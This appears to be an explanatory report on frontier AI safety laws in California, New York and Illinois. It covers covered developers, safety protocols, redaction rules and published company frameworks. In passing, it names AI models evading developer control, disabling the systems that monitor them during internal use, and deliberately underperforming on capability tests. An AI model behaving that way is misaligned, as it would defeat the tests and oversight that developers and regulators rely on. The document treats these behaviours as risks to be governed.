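# Mandated safety protocols and sworn attestation for frontier AI developers

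## The duties, the laws that impose them and the developers they cover

Mandated safety protocols are rules for handling severe risks that an AI developer must, by law, write for itself and follow. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted such a mandate since September 2025. The laws cover companies that train frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They put most of the burden on large frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. These developers must write, publish and follow a safety protocol (a "frontier AI framework" in the statutes), review it every year and make no materially false statement about it. Some bills would also have required developers to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, but none of the three enacted laws includes that requirement.

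### The problem and the chain of accountability

The developer of a frontier model knows far more about its dangers than anyone outside the company. Its staff run the tests for dangerous capabilities, watch how the model behaves in internal use before release, and know how well the company guards the model's weights (the numerical parameters a thief would need to run a copy). The public and state officials without special powers see only the product and whatever the company chose to publish alongside it. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the California statute, opens with legislative findings that the major developers already publish safety protocols voluntarily, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" to protect the public.

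Why not simply set safety standards? Because it is far from clear yet what the standards should be. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a think-tank study with Scott Singer as lead writer, call this an evidence dilemma: rules that come too early may entrench policies that do not work, and rules that come too late leave people exposed in the meantime. Their way out is for the state to trust companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies get the power to verify what the companies claim. They trace this "trust but verify" approach to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy of June 2025. (The study is not quite a view from outside. Its contributors include people who have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives developers' reports.)

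In statutory form, the idea becomes a chain of accountability:

1. A written commitment. The developer sets down how it will recognise dangerous capabilities in a model and what it will do about them.
2. Publication, so that outsiders can hold the company's conduct against its words.
3. Periodic review, with reasons for any material change, so that the company cannot let the document go stale or quietly water it down.
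4. A statement someone answers for. If the company claims to have followed its protocol and has not, the claim can itself be a violation.
5. A check by somebody other than the author of the statement: an auditor, an employee who speaks up, a state office that reads incident reports.
6. A penalty.

Suppose a company's protocol commits it to withhold any model that gives expert-level help with a pathogen until certain safeguards work, and the company releases such a model without them. All three laws provide a fine for breaking the protocol, and if the company's release document claims compliance, that is potentially another violation. But the attorney general has to find out what the tests showed, and the company holds the results. Enforcement also depends heavily on how specific the protocol is, which the states leave largely to the developer. A promise only to "consider appropriate safeguards"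 would be hard to break. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), states that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures.

The law firm Akerman loosely compares the Illinois version of this scheme to federal securities law, since the state requires companies to disclose information and leaves the public and other actors to judge whether their models are good or bad. But investors judge a company's disclosures daily through its share price, and nothing comparable exists for safety protocols. It is also not obvious that most readers could tell a good protocol from a bad one.

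### From one vetoed bill to three laws

The first attempt, SB 1047, imposed much heavier duties. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill, and the California legislature passed it in 2024. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts that it placed obligations on developers, providers of computing power and even auditors, and that it required a "kill switch", the ability to shut a model down completely. Versions of the bill also contained the perjury clause. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, whose final report set out "trust but verify". According to CSIS, the experts considered transparency a key way to enable research on frontier AI safety and proposed that independent outsiders evaluate models.

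Wiener had another bill pending, SB 53, and in July 2025 he proposed to amend it with transparency requirements and stronger whistleblower protections, as Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported at the time. It lost a good deal on its way to the governor. By the account of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the late amendments, which answered "opposition concerns", did the following among other things:

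- removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030
- raised the revenue line for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million
- took away the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers
- moved risk assessments of internally used models out of public view, leaving confidential summaries for the state.

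Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, as Center Forward (2026) notes.

New York began with a more ambitious bill but ended up with nearly the same law. The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that pose certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment. An earlier draft covered models that cost $100 million or more to train and required regular third-party audits. *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, objected to that draft because it saw the real danger in access to dangerous precursor materials, not in AI systems. That is a reasonable point about chemical and biological weapons, although it does not show that expert advice adds nothing to the danger. It does not apply to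 cyberattacks or to models that escape their developer's control.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating an amendment with lawmakers, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaces the original article with one that closely follows California's law, with no bar on releases and no audit requirement. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes the loss of the audit to months of negotiation under heavy industry influence. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

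Illinois's SB 315 is the first of these laws to make independent audits compulsory. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to most accounts, including Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

CSIS concludes that the heaviest proposals failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. This seems right for all three states, though Illinois's audit is a partial exception. It also means that the laws added an obligation to have a safety protocol and a consequence for ignoring it, but did not invent the protocol itself.

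### What the three laws require

The table follows AGORA's copy of the California statute, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Frontier developers (over 10^26 operations); most duties only for large ones (over $500 million revenue, with affiliates) | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York; exempts academic research at accredited New York universities | Same thresholds as California |
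| Protocol | Large developers write, implement and comply with one on ten topics | Same ten topics, described "in detail" | Same ten topics as California, from 1 January 2028 |
| Publication | Protocol on the website; transparency report at each model's release; redactions allowed for listed reasons | Same | Same, with risk summaries in machine-readable form |
| Review | At least once a year; material changes published with reasons within 30 days | Same | Same |
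| Attestation | None; ban on materially false or misleading statements | No attestation of compliance; same ban; disclosure statement on identity and ownership, renewed every two years | As New York, but renewed every year |
| Audit | None | None | Yearly, by an independent third party, from 1 January 2028 |
| Incident deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; same 24-hour rule | 72 hours from reasonable belief; same 24-hour rule |
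| Regulator | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general sues | New office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general sues | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general sues |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |

The attestation row has the fewest entries. All three states hold the company liable for false statements, but none requires a named officer to sign anything about compliance. The disclosure statement in New York and Illinois identifies the developer, its owners and a contact, rather than attesting to compliance.

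California also requires little verification, considering how much the slogan emphasises it. The state receives incident reports, employees' complaints and (by default every three months) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. But SB 53 itself does not require an audit or entitle the Office of Emergency Services to see the test results behind a summary. Ziosi and colleagues, who favour the law, concede that California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem.

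The Illinois Act delays only two duties, the protocol and the audit, until 1 January 2028. The disclosure statement is due on 1 January 2027. Transparency reports, incident reports, the ban on false statements and the whistleblower rules have no date of their own, so they begin when the Act takes effect, which Morrison Foerster and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* both put at 1 January 2027. Accounts of this timetable disagree. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has "many substantive compliance obligations" starting in 2028, and one sentence in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* can be read as postponing transparency reports and incident reports until then as well, which the statute does not support.

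During 2027, a large developer must publish summaries of the risk assessments it conducted under its protocol in its Illinois transparency report, although Illinois will not yet require a protocol. This should rarely matter, because a company of this size will almost certainly have already written one for California.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

A protocol only has to deal with catastrophic risk, and the legislatures drew the term narrowly, in almost identical words. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model, through the way its developer builds, stores, uses or releases it, will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or in causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident, and the model must be doing at least one of the following:

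- providing expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A model that contributes to twenty deaths in each of ten unrelated incidents does not meet these conditions, because no single incident passes the threshold of 50. A model that damages the mental health of a million users does not meet them either, because that conduct is not on the list. A crash that erases $50 billion in share value does not count, because the statutes exclude lost equity value from property damage. They also exclude lawful federal government activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

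The exclusion for public information is harder to apply. A risk does not count if it comes from information that the public can already get, "in a substantially similar form", without using a foundation model. The exclusion clearly covers information in a chemistry textbook. The statutes do not settle whether it also covers a working procedure that was not itself public, but that a model assembled from fragments in forty obscure papers after correcting their mistakes. Nor do they attach a probability to "foreseeable and material". The developer initially decides these questions, since it writes the protocol and sets the thresholds in it.

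### Testing a company against the thresholds

The example developer is an invented company with annual revenue of $2 billion. It has spent $1.5 billion on AI development over 36 months and has trained one model with 3×10^26 operations. It is a frontier developer because the model's training used three times the threshold amount of computing, and a large one because its revenue is four times the $500 million threshold. The heavier duties therefore apply to it in all three states, though in New York and Illinois only once those laws are in force. Its development spending does not affect this result because none of the three laws has a spending test.

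Most real cases will be about as easy as this one. The definitions matter when the facts move.

The statutes add a developer's gross revenue to that of its affiliates, meaning every person that controls the developer, is controlled by it or shares a controller with it. If the example developer earned only $200 million itself and a sister company under the same parent earned the other $1.8 billion, the result would be the same. A corporate group therefore cannot avoid coverage by housing its laboratory in a small subsidiary. An investor with a large stake but no control is not an affiliate, so its revenue is not counted.

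Revenue is measured over the preceding calendar year. A developer with revenue of $400 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 therefore does not become large until 1 January 2028. In Illinois, its audit duty begins 90 days later, at the end of March.

Later training counts towards the computing threshold. If a company trains a base model with 8×10^25 operations and then uses 3×10^25 for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1×10^26 and the model is a frontier model, although no single run reached the threshold. The law is less clear when a different firm does the later training. If another firm downloads a base model trained with 9×10^25 operations and adds 2×10^25 of its own, the finished model exceeds the threshold. But in AGORA's text of the California law, a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" the threshold amount of computing power, and this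 firm has used less than a quarter of it. On a natural reading, neither firm is a frontier developer, so nobody owes the duties for that model.

The California and New York laws cover anyone who has "initiated the training" of a frontier model and intends to use the threshold amount of compute. If the example developer had started its 3×10^26 run this morning, it would already need a protocol, but its transparency report would not be due until it made the model available to third parties. The Illinois General Assembly kept the reference to initiating training but dropped the words about intention. The result is presumably the same, since the reference to starting a run would make little sense if only finished runs counted.

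### The smaller developer with the same model

If the example developer and its affiliates had only $300 million in revenue, the same model would pose the same risks, but most of the duties would no longer apply. The company would not need a protocol, so it would have none to review or violate. It would not have to send the state summaries of risks from internal use. Illinois could not require an audit, and neither Illinois nor New York could require a disclosure statement. The company's transparency report would need only seven items: a website, a means of contact, the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. The company would not have to disclose whether anyone had tested the model for its ability to help with nerve agents.

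A smaller frontier developer must still report critical safety incidents, must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk and, in California and Illinois, must not retaliate against protected whistleblowers. But the main penalty clauses in AGORA's copy of SB 53, the New York State Legislature's text and the Illinois General Assembly's enrolled bill name only large frontier developers. A smaller developer that withholds an incident report breaks the law but faces no fine under those clauses.

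The California legislators wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". That is a sensible aim, but a company with a 3×10^26 model is not behind the frontier by the law's own definition, even if its revenue is small. Training at that scale is expensive, and the affiliate rule covers a laboratory with a rich parent company, so it may be rare for such a developer to fall below the revenue threshold. An independent laboratory funded by investors still could, because investment is not revenue. It could raise several billion dollars and train a leading model before it had sold much.

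A developer can also avoid the duties by training more efficiently. If it reaches the same capabilities with 9×10^25 operations, it has no duties under any of the three Acts, even with $2 billion in revenue. Computing power is only a proxy for capability, and it becomes a worse one as training methods improve. Its serious advantage is that a company can count operations and revenue before it trains anything, whereas it learns what a model can do only by testing it.

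The legislators acknowledged this gap in their findings in SB 53 (AGORA's copy). They wrote that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that further legislation may then be necessary. The California Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the Act's definitions, but only the legislature can act on the recommendation.

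## Writing the safety protocol

AGORA's copy of California's SB 53 and the New York State Legislature's amended RAISE Act both require a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety protocol. The duty to comply matters most because it makes what the company writes legally binding. The requirements for the protocol's content are much softer. California's protocol "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" ten matters, while New York's "describes in detail how" the developer "handles" them.

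California's July 2025 draft required more description than the final Act does. According to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers had to describe their practices "in specific detail", including how far outsiders could reproduce the risk assessments, and whom the company would notify after an incident and when. The final Act omits this wording but includes the duty to comply, which the committee's summary does not mention.

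### The ten matters

Neither statute defines an adequate entry. A workable test is whether an outsider who later obtained the company's records could tell if the company had done what it promised. The table applies this test to each matter, using illustrative examples that are not statutory language.

| Matter | Contents of an adequate entry | A weak entry |
|---|---|---|
| Standards and best practices | Each standard by name, with the parts the company adopts and the parts it leaves out | "We draw on leading standards" |
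| Capability thresholds | A capability, a test for it, the result that counts as crossing the line, and how hard testers must try to draw the capability out | "We act when a model gives attackers significant help" |
| Mitigations | Particular safeguards for each threshold, and how well they must work | A list of measures the company "may" use |
| Decision to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house | Who decides, on what evidence, and which result blocks the decision | "Leadership weighs all relevant factors" |
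| Third-party assessment | Which risks outsiders assess, when, with what access, and whether they may publish | "We seek outside input where useful" |
| Updating the protocol | Events that trigger a revision, and how much change to a model calls for a new transparency report | "We update this document as needed" |
| Security of unreleased model weights | The kind of attacker, inside or outside, that the controls must stop, and the controls themselves | "We follow industry-standard security" |
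| Critical safety incidents | Ways of detecting them, the person who classifies them, and deadlines for acting | "Staff escalate incidents as appropriate" |
| Internal governance | The post that answers for compliance, and who can overrule it | "We maintain suitable oversight" |
| Risk from internal use | Tests that come before wide use inside the company, and ways of noticing a model that evades monitoring | A protocol that covers only released models |

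A safety protocol restrains a company only if it requires specific mitigations at each threshold and makes deployment depend on them. Suppose a protocol precisely defines a dangerous level of biological skill, lists six safeguards and gives the release decision to the chief executive. If it does not require any of those safeguards at the dangerous level, the chief executive can release a model that reaches it without them.

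A developer must publish a new transparency report whenever it releases a "substantially modified" model, and the protocol's entry on updating must describe how the developer decides that a modification is substantial. A company that writes "when we judge the change to be significant" largely leaves itself free to decide when it must report.

The entry on internal use exists because a model can do harm before any customer uses it, for instance by disabling the systems that monitor it while staff use it for research. Both statutes mention models that circumvent oversight.

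Adequate entries can be short. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template from METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models. Under the template, the developer runs lighter tests at trigger points that include each doubling of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods). The developer also gives outside evaluators the most capable versions of a model, including versions with minimal safeguards. Each of these commitments takes about a sentence and is easy to check. METR does not offer the template as its recommendation, and it warns that the example mitigations may be insufficient.

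### No required level of safety

A developer can address all ten matters and still accept a great deal of risk. The statutes refer to thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", which lets the developer choose them. It could set its threshold for biological weapons at a model that designs, produces and releases a new pathogen without human help, and treat everything below that as acceptable.

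Such a protocol would probably be lawful in California, provided that the company followed it and described it truthfully. The best counterargument is that California's Act defines a frontier AI framework as protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so an attorney general could argue that a document that manages nothing does not qualify. In New York, the attorney general could add that a thin entry is not "in detail". But California's legislators seem to have accepted that their Act does not guarantee safety. They admit in their findings, as given in AGORA's copy, that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

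An early print of the RAISE bill (S. 6953-A) would have gone much further. The New York State Senate's text required protections that, if the developer implemented them successfully, "would appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm", which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. It barred the developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. It also made three demands that would have helped outsiders to hold the company to its protocol:

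- The protocol had to state its requirements with "sufficient detail and specificity" for the developer or a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the company had followed them.
- It had to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance.
- The developer had to record its tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them.

The amended Act has none of the three. It keeps the words "in detail" and requires a description of "internal governance practices", but neither is a good substitute. A company could spend forty pages detailing how it deliberates without including anything that anyone could prove it had violated. If a protocol makes "the company" responsible, an investigator has to reconstruct who decided what.

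The early bill also used vague words, such as "reasonable" and "appropriate", but a court would ultimately have decided which risks were unreasonable. Under the enacted laws, the developer mostly decides this when it writes its thresholds.

### What three developers have published

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, the first such plan from a major developer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic's summary says the framework covers cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and the risks of AI sabotage and loss of control. It describes capability tiers for these risks and how the company approaches mitigation, protects model weights and responds to incidents.

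The company also keeps a voluntary policy, now Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), and reserves the right to let it differ from the framework it designates under SB 53. The duty to comply presumably applies only to the designated framework. When Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded Anthropic in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, they chose an earlier version of the voluntary policy over the framework because they found the policy more comprehensive, so at that point the fuller set of promises was apparently in the document that the law does not enforce.

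OpenAI has made a similar split. OpenAI (2026) announced on 28 May that its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, while a new document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how it meets legal requirements. The new document is OpenAI's protocol under SB 53. It defines three tiers of capability for each of cyber offence, weapons and loss of control. A model reaches the second weapons tier when it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Fixing the year is good drafting, because a comparison with current tools would make each new model look less dangerous as its competitors improved.

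However, the framework does not quantify "meaningful". OpenAI states that it set performance levels for its tests in advance, but the framework does not list the tests or the levels. The company makes the final determination by "holistic judgment". It also calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory and has no tiers for harmful manipulation. The lack of manipulation tiers does not matter under SB 53, whose list of catastrophic risks includes loss of control but not manipulation.

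OpenAI commits to not deploying a model without further mitigations if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. It also documents why it considers a risk acceptable and when that reasoning might stop holding. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable, and its framework does not tie particular safeguards to particular tiers. The company also writes that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, but it does not promise to do so again.

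The other entries vary a good deal:

- Weight security is fairly concrete. OpenAI lists encryption, multi-factor authentication, approval by more than one person and detailed logging, all of which an inspector could verify.
- On outside assessors, the company "may solicit" their input. A year without any would be consistent with that sentence.
- For incidents, it refers to a separate response plan, so the framework itself contains few of the procedures.
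- On governance, it makes a legal entity, OpenAI OpCo LLC, responsible for compliance in the United States, rather than an officer.
- On internal use, it applies its risk process "in some cases" and only to risks from models that circumvent oversight. The statutory topic is broader, since it covers all catastrophic risk from internal use and gives circumvention as one example.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists in version 3.0, is a voluntary document of the kind companies promised at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. Stelling and colleagues credit Google DeepMind with the widest coverage of risks among the twelve companies they studied. They also praise its security entry, which ties capability thresholds to a scale of security levels from the think tank RAND and gives reasons for each pairing. The thresholds themselves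 are less clear, because they mark a "heightened risk of severe harm", which the company does not define. Google DeepMind lists safeguards that a response "may include", and it sets no explicit criteria for acceptable risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend).

OpenAI and Google DeepMind are both most concrete about computer security and least concrete about what would stop a release. Security engineers have decades of standards to draw on, but there is no agreed method for deciding how much help with a pathogen is too much. As a result, the duty to comply is weakest for decisions about whether to stop a release, where the public has most reason to care about it.

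### How graders score the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into four equally weighted dimensions. They scored each criterion from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and gave hedged wording such as "may consider" a lower score than a firm promise. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed all of it.

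Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The last row of the table shows the score of a hypothetical framework combining the best provision that any of the twelve companies has adopted on each criterion.

| | Overall | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
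| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% |
| Median of twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best provisions combined | 51% | 47% | 28% | 54% | 75% |

The low ceiling for analysis and evaluation is relevant to the entry on thresholds. No company stated the maximum risk it would accept as a combination of severity and probability, and eight of the twelve scored 10% or less on numerical capability thresholds. Governance, by contrast, has a high ceiling and a low median, so a company could improve there by copying its peers. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors, and all twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

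The graders deliberately chose an aspirational benchmark and scored what companies had written, not what they do, so 34% should not be read as a failing grade. They gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, but note that AI Lab Watch, an index that also considers companies' conduct and research, gives Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. These limitations are serious for judging safety, but they matter less for judging how much the statutes can enforce, because a duty to follow a document can require no more than the document does.

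The study's timing is a more awkward limitation. The study graded Anthropic's voluntary policy of May 2025 and came out before OpenAI's governance framework, so it provides a baseline for the period before SB 53 took effect. It cannot show whether the documents companies wrote for the law are better or worse.

Nor does a numerical threshold guarantee a demanding one. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which publishes an index of AI companies' safety practices, describes two numbers in xAI's Risk Management Framework. A model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark for honesty. Anybody with the results could check the second threshold, yet a model that lied in 49% of the cases would pass. (These numbers also sit uneasily with the finding by Stelling and colleagues that no company specifies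 measurable thresholds for its safeguards.)

### Does the law reward vague promises?

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it listed among the bill's requirements that companies be accountable for the commitments in their frameworks or face monetary penalties. That accountability is the purpose of the duty to comply, but critics can argue that it creates a perverse incentive. The laws penalise a company for breaking its protocol but not for promising little in it. A company is more likely to break a precise promise than a vague one, and the attorney general is more likely to be able to prove the breach. The most careful developer therefore bears the greatest legal risk, and a cautious lawyer will change "will" to "may" and replace numbers with adjectives.

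There is some evidence for this, but it is hard to interpret. The two-document approach at Anthropic and OpenAI fits the argument, since it keeps some commitments outside the statutory duty, but it also fits the more mundane explanation that a compliance document only has to contain what the law requires. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds and that the final version of August 2025 did not. Between the two versions, xAI released Grok 4, whose cyber capabilities exceeded the draft's thresholds. That looks bad, but Newsom had not yet signed SB 53, so there was no legal duty to comply. Companies evidently have other reasons to avoid precision, including competition and uncertainty about what their tests measure.

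The incentive to write a vague protocol also depends on the size of the fines. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.05% of the example developer's annual revenue, and a lawsuit and its publicity would probably worry the company more. Developers likely do have an incentive to be vague, but it would be much stronger under a law with heavy penalties and the same freedom to choose what to promise.

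Defenders of the enacted approach can reply that developers need flexibility. Anthropic argues that legislation should not lock in technical approaches that may stop making sense. This worry is reasonable, since a test that separates dangerous models from harmless ones today may be useless in a year, but it supports easy amendment rather than vague drafting. The laws let a developer change its protocol whenever it likes, as long as it publishes the change with reasons, so a company can write a precise threshold now and replace it when the test goes out of date. Anthropic itself regards it as a merit of the law that developers cannot make such changes quietly.

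Publication might also pressure companies with empty protocols. Once one developer commits to a specific measure, its competitors can hardly call it impractical, and Stelling and colleagues expect their grades on each criterion to help with this. But companies have published these frameworks, and outsiders have graded them, since 2024, and the median score is still 18%. Comparison can also lower standards. In the policies the study graded, OpenAI and Anthropic both allowed themselves to consider competitors' weaker practices when judging their own safeguards.

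A different reply is that vague wording offers less protection than lawyers might hope. A company that promises "appropriate" safeguards cannot be sure that a judge will interpret the word as it does, and what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. This uncertainty gives the company some reason to be careful, but it does not help outsiders predict what the company will do.

A rule setting minimum content for protocols seems the most promising answer. A regulator could require every threshold to name a test, a result and a consequence, while leaving the developer to choose all three. This would be close to the specificity test in the early RAISE bill, and would not require officials to know which level of capability is dangerous. *Trust but Verify*, a think-tank study by Singer and colleagues, lists the level of detail in protocols among the choices California makes in implementing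 SB 53. It is unclear how California would impose its choice, because the Act's section on protocols gives no agency the power to write rules about their contents. The amended New York Act has a section on rulemaking authority, which may give the new office there more room to write such rules.

### One threshold clause in two versions

The example developer needs a threshold for cyberattacks that a model carries out on its own. Its lawyers might propose this clause:

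> If evaluations indicate that a model could provide meaningful uplift to cyberattacks, we will consider appropriate safeguards before release.

Its safety team could instead adapt a clause from the example framework by METR, which draws the line at 50% reliability on offensive cyber challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours:

> Before every release, and after at least two weeks of work on prompts and tools, we test the model on 40 offensive cyber tasks that take a median human expert about eight hours. If it solves 20 or more without human help, we do not release it until (a) we have a system that verifies each customer's identity before giving them access to the model's advanced cyber functions, and (b) outside testers succeed in fewer than 10 of 1,000 attempts to get help with a prohibited attack. The head of security signs the record of all tests.

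| What the company does | Under the vague clause | Under the checkable clause |
|---|---|---|
| The model solves 24 tasks. A meeting concludes that existing filters suffice, and the company releases the model without the outside test. | Allowed | Forbidden |
| The model solves 24 tasks. Outside testers succeed in 30 of 1,000 attempts, and the company releases it after discussing the result. | Allowed | Forbidden |
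| The company skips all the tests to meet a launch date. | Allowed, since no evaluation indicated anything | Forbidden |
| The model solves 24 tasks, and the company releases it without anybody considering safeguards. | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| The model solves 19 tasks, and the company releases it without anybody considering safeguards. | Arguably forbidden | Allowed |

The vague clause forbids little more than releasing a model without considering safeguards. It also gives the company a reason not to test, because only an evaluation can trigger the promise. To prove a breach, the attorney general would have to show that nobody considered safeguards, and a calendar entry for a meeting might defeat the case. Under the checkable clause, the test records and the release date would usually be enough to prove a breach.

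The last row shows a drawback of precision. A model that solves 19 tasks is hardly safer than one that solves 20, and the vague clause at least leaves room to argue about such a close case. The company could reduce this problem by adding a lower tier, say at 12 tasks, that requires lighter safeguards.

The checkable clause can also fail even when the company follows its wording. The testers might make little effort during their two weeks, or the model might underperform on purpose, an ability that OpenAI includes among the examples for its lowest loss-of-control tier. The company also chose the threshold of 20 tasks itself. If it had chosen 38, it could have released a model that solved 37 tasks, added no new safeguards, and still complied with its protocol.

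## Publishing the protocol and deciding what to redact

A precise protocol helps outsiders only if they can read it and find out what the developer did under it. They can read the protocol once it is published, and they can learn what the developer did from the transparency report at each release. The developer may redact both documents.

### What a transparency report contains

The report is due by the time the developer makes the model available to third parties. AGORA's copy of SB 53 excludes giving the model to outsiders mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it, but it has no exception for small releases. If the example developer gives ten banks a private preview, the report is due by that day. The developer might argue that the banks are only evaluating the model, but that would be hard to defend if they use it for their ordinary work.

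Besides the seven basic items that every frontier developer must publish, a large one must include summaries of:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk that it conducted under its protocol
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which third-party evaluators took part
- the other steps it took to fulfil the protocol for this model.

The New York State Legislature copied this list almost word for word. In both states, developers can use a system card, the technical document many laboratories already publish with a new model, as the report.

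Neither statute defines how much detail a summary needs. The first item covers only assessments that the developer conducted under its own protocol, so a protocol that requires few tests leads to a short report. The developer must describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, but it need not name them or say whether they agreed with its conclusions.

According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required developers to disclose when a model exceeded one of their capability thresholds, document what they did about it, and state whether they could still shut the model down. An attorney general could argue that the "results" in the final Act include a crossed threshold, but the earlier wording would have made that argument unnecessary.

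Some documents will be neither published nor available through public records requests. California exempts incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use and employees' reports from its public records law, and New York exempts the first two.

### The redaction rule, step by step

The rule is the same in both statutes, apart from trivial wording:

1. The developer may remove information if this is "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or the national security of the United States, or to comply with federal or state law.
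2. In the published version, it must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the concerns behind the redaction permit.
3. It must keep the unredacted information for five years.

Trade secrecy is probably the broadest of the listed grounds for redaction, which don't include embarrassment or fear of lawsuits. The New York State Legislature's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), the version passed in June 2025, defined a trade secret as almost any business or technical information that has economic value because others lack it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The amended Act doesn't define the term, but under the June definition an expensive testing method could easily qualify. A bad test result fits less well, since hiding it mostly protects the company's reputation.

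Under the second step, a company can't black out text without saying what kind of information it removed and why. A note such as "Redacted: names of the pathogens in our tests, for public safety" would be enough. The company has to give this description only as far as the concerns behind the redaction permit. That limit makes sense for rare cases, such as a security hole that a reader could find from any description of it. Usually the company can name the category of information without revealing the contents.

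The statutes do not specify when the five-year period for keeping the full text starts, but publication is the natural reading. If the example developer publishes a redacted report in January 2027 and still sells the model in 2033, it may already have deleted the full text. New York's penalty clause covers missing or non-compliant documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the protocol, but it does not obviously cover deleting the full text too early.

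A more serious gap is that the redaction rule covers only what a developer writes into the document. If the developer leaves a detail out, it has nothing to justify or retain. Summaries normally leave things out, so a developer can avoid most of the rule by writing a brief one. In a protocol, it can get a similar effect by referring to a separate internal plan, as OpenAI does for incidents.

### Who may read the unredacted text

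Both legislatures first passed bills that let the state see the redacted material. The vetoed SB 1047, formally the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), and the June 2025 version of the RAISE Act differ from the enacted texts as follows.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act |
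|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for redaction | Public safety, trade secrets, legally confidential information | The same, plus the privacy of employees and customers | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other law |
| Copy of the redacted protocol | Public, and sent to the attorney general | Public, and sent to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division | Public |
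| Access to the unredacted protocol | Attorney general, on request | The same two state bodies on request, with only the redactions that federal law requires | No express right in the sections on transparency |
| Retention | While the model is available, plus five years | While the model is deployed, plus five years | Five years |

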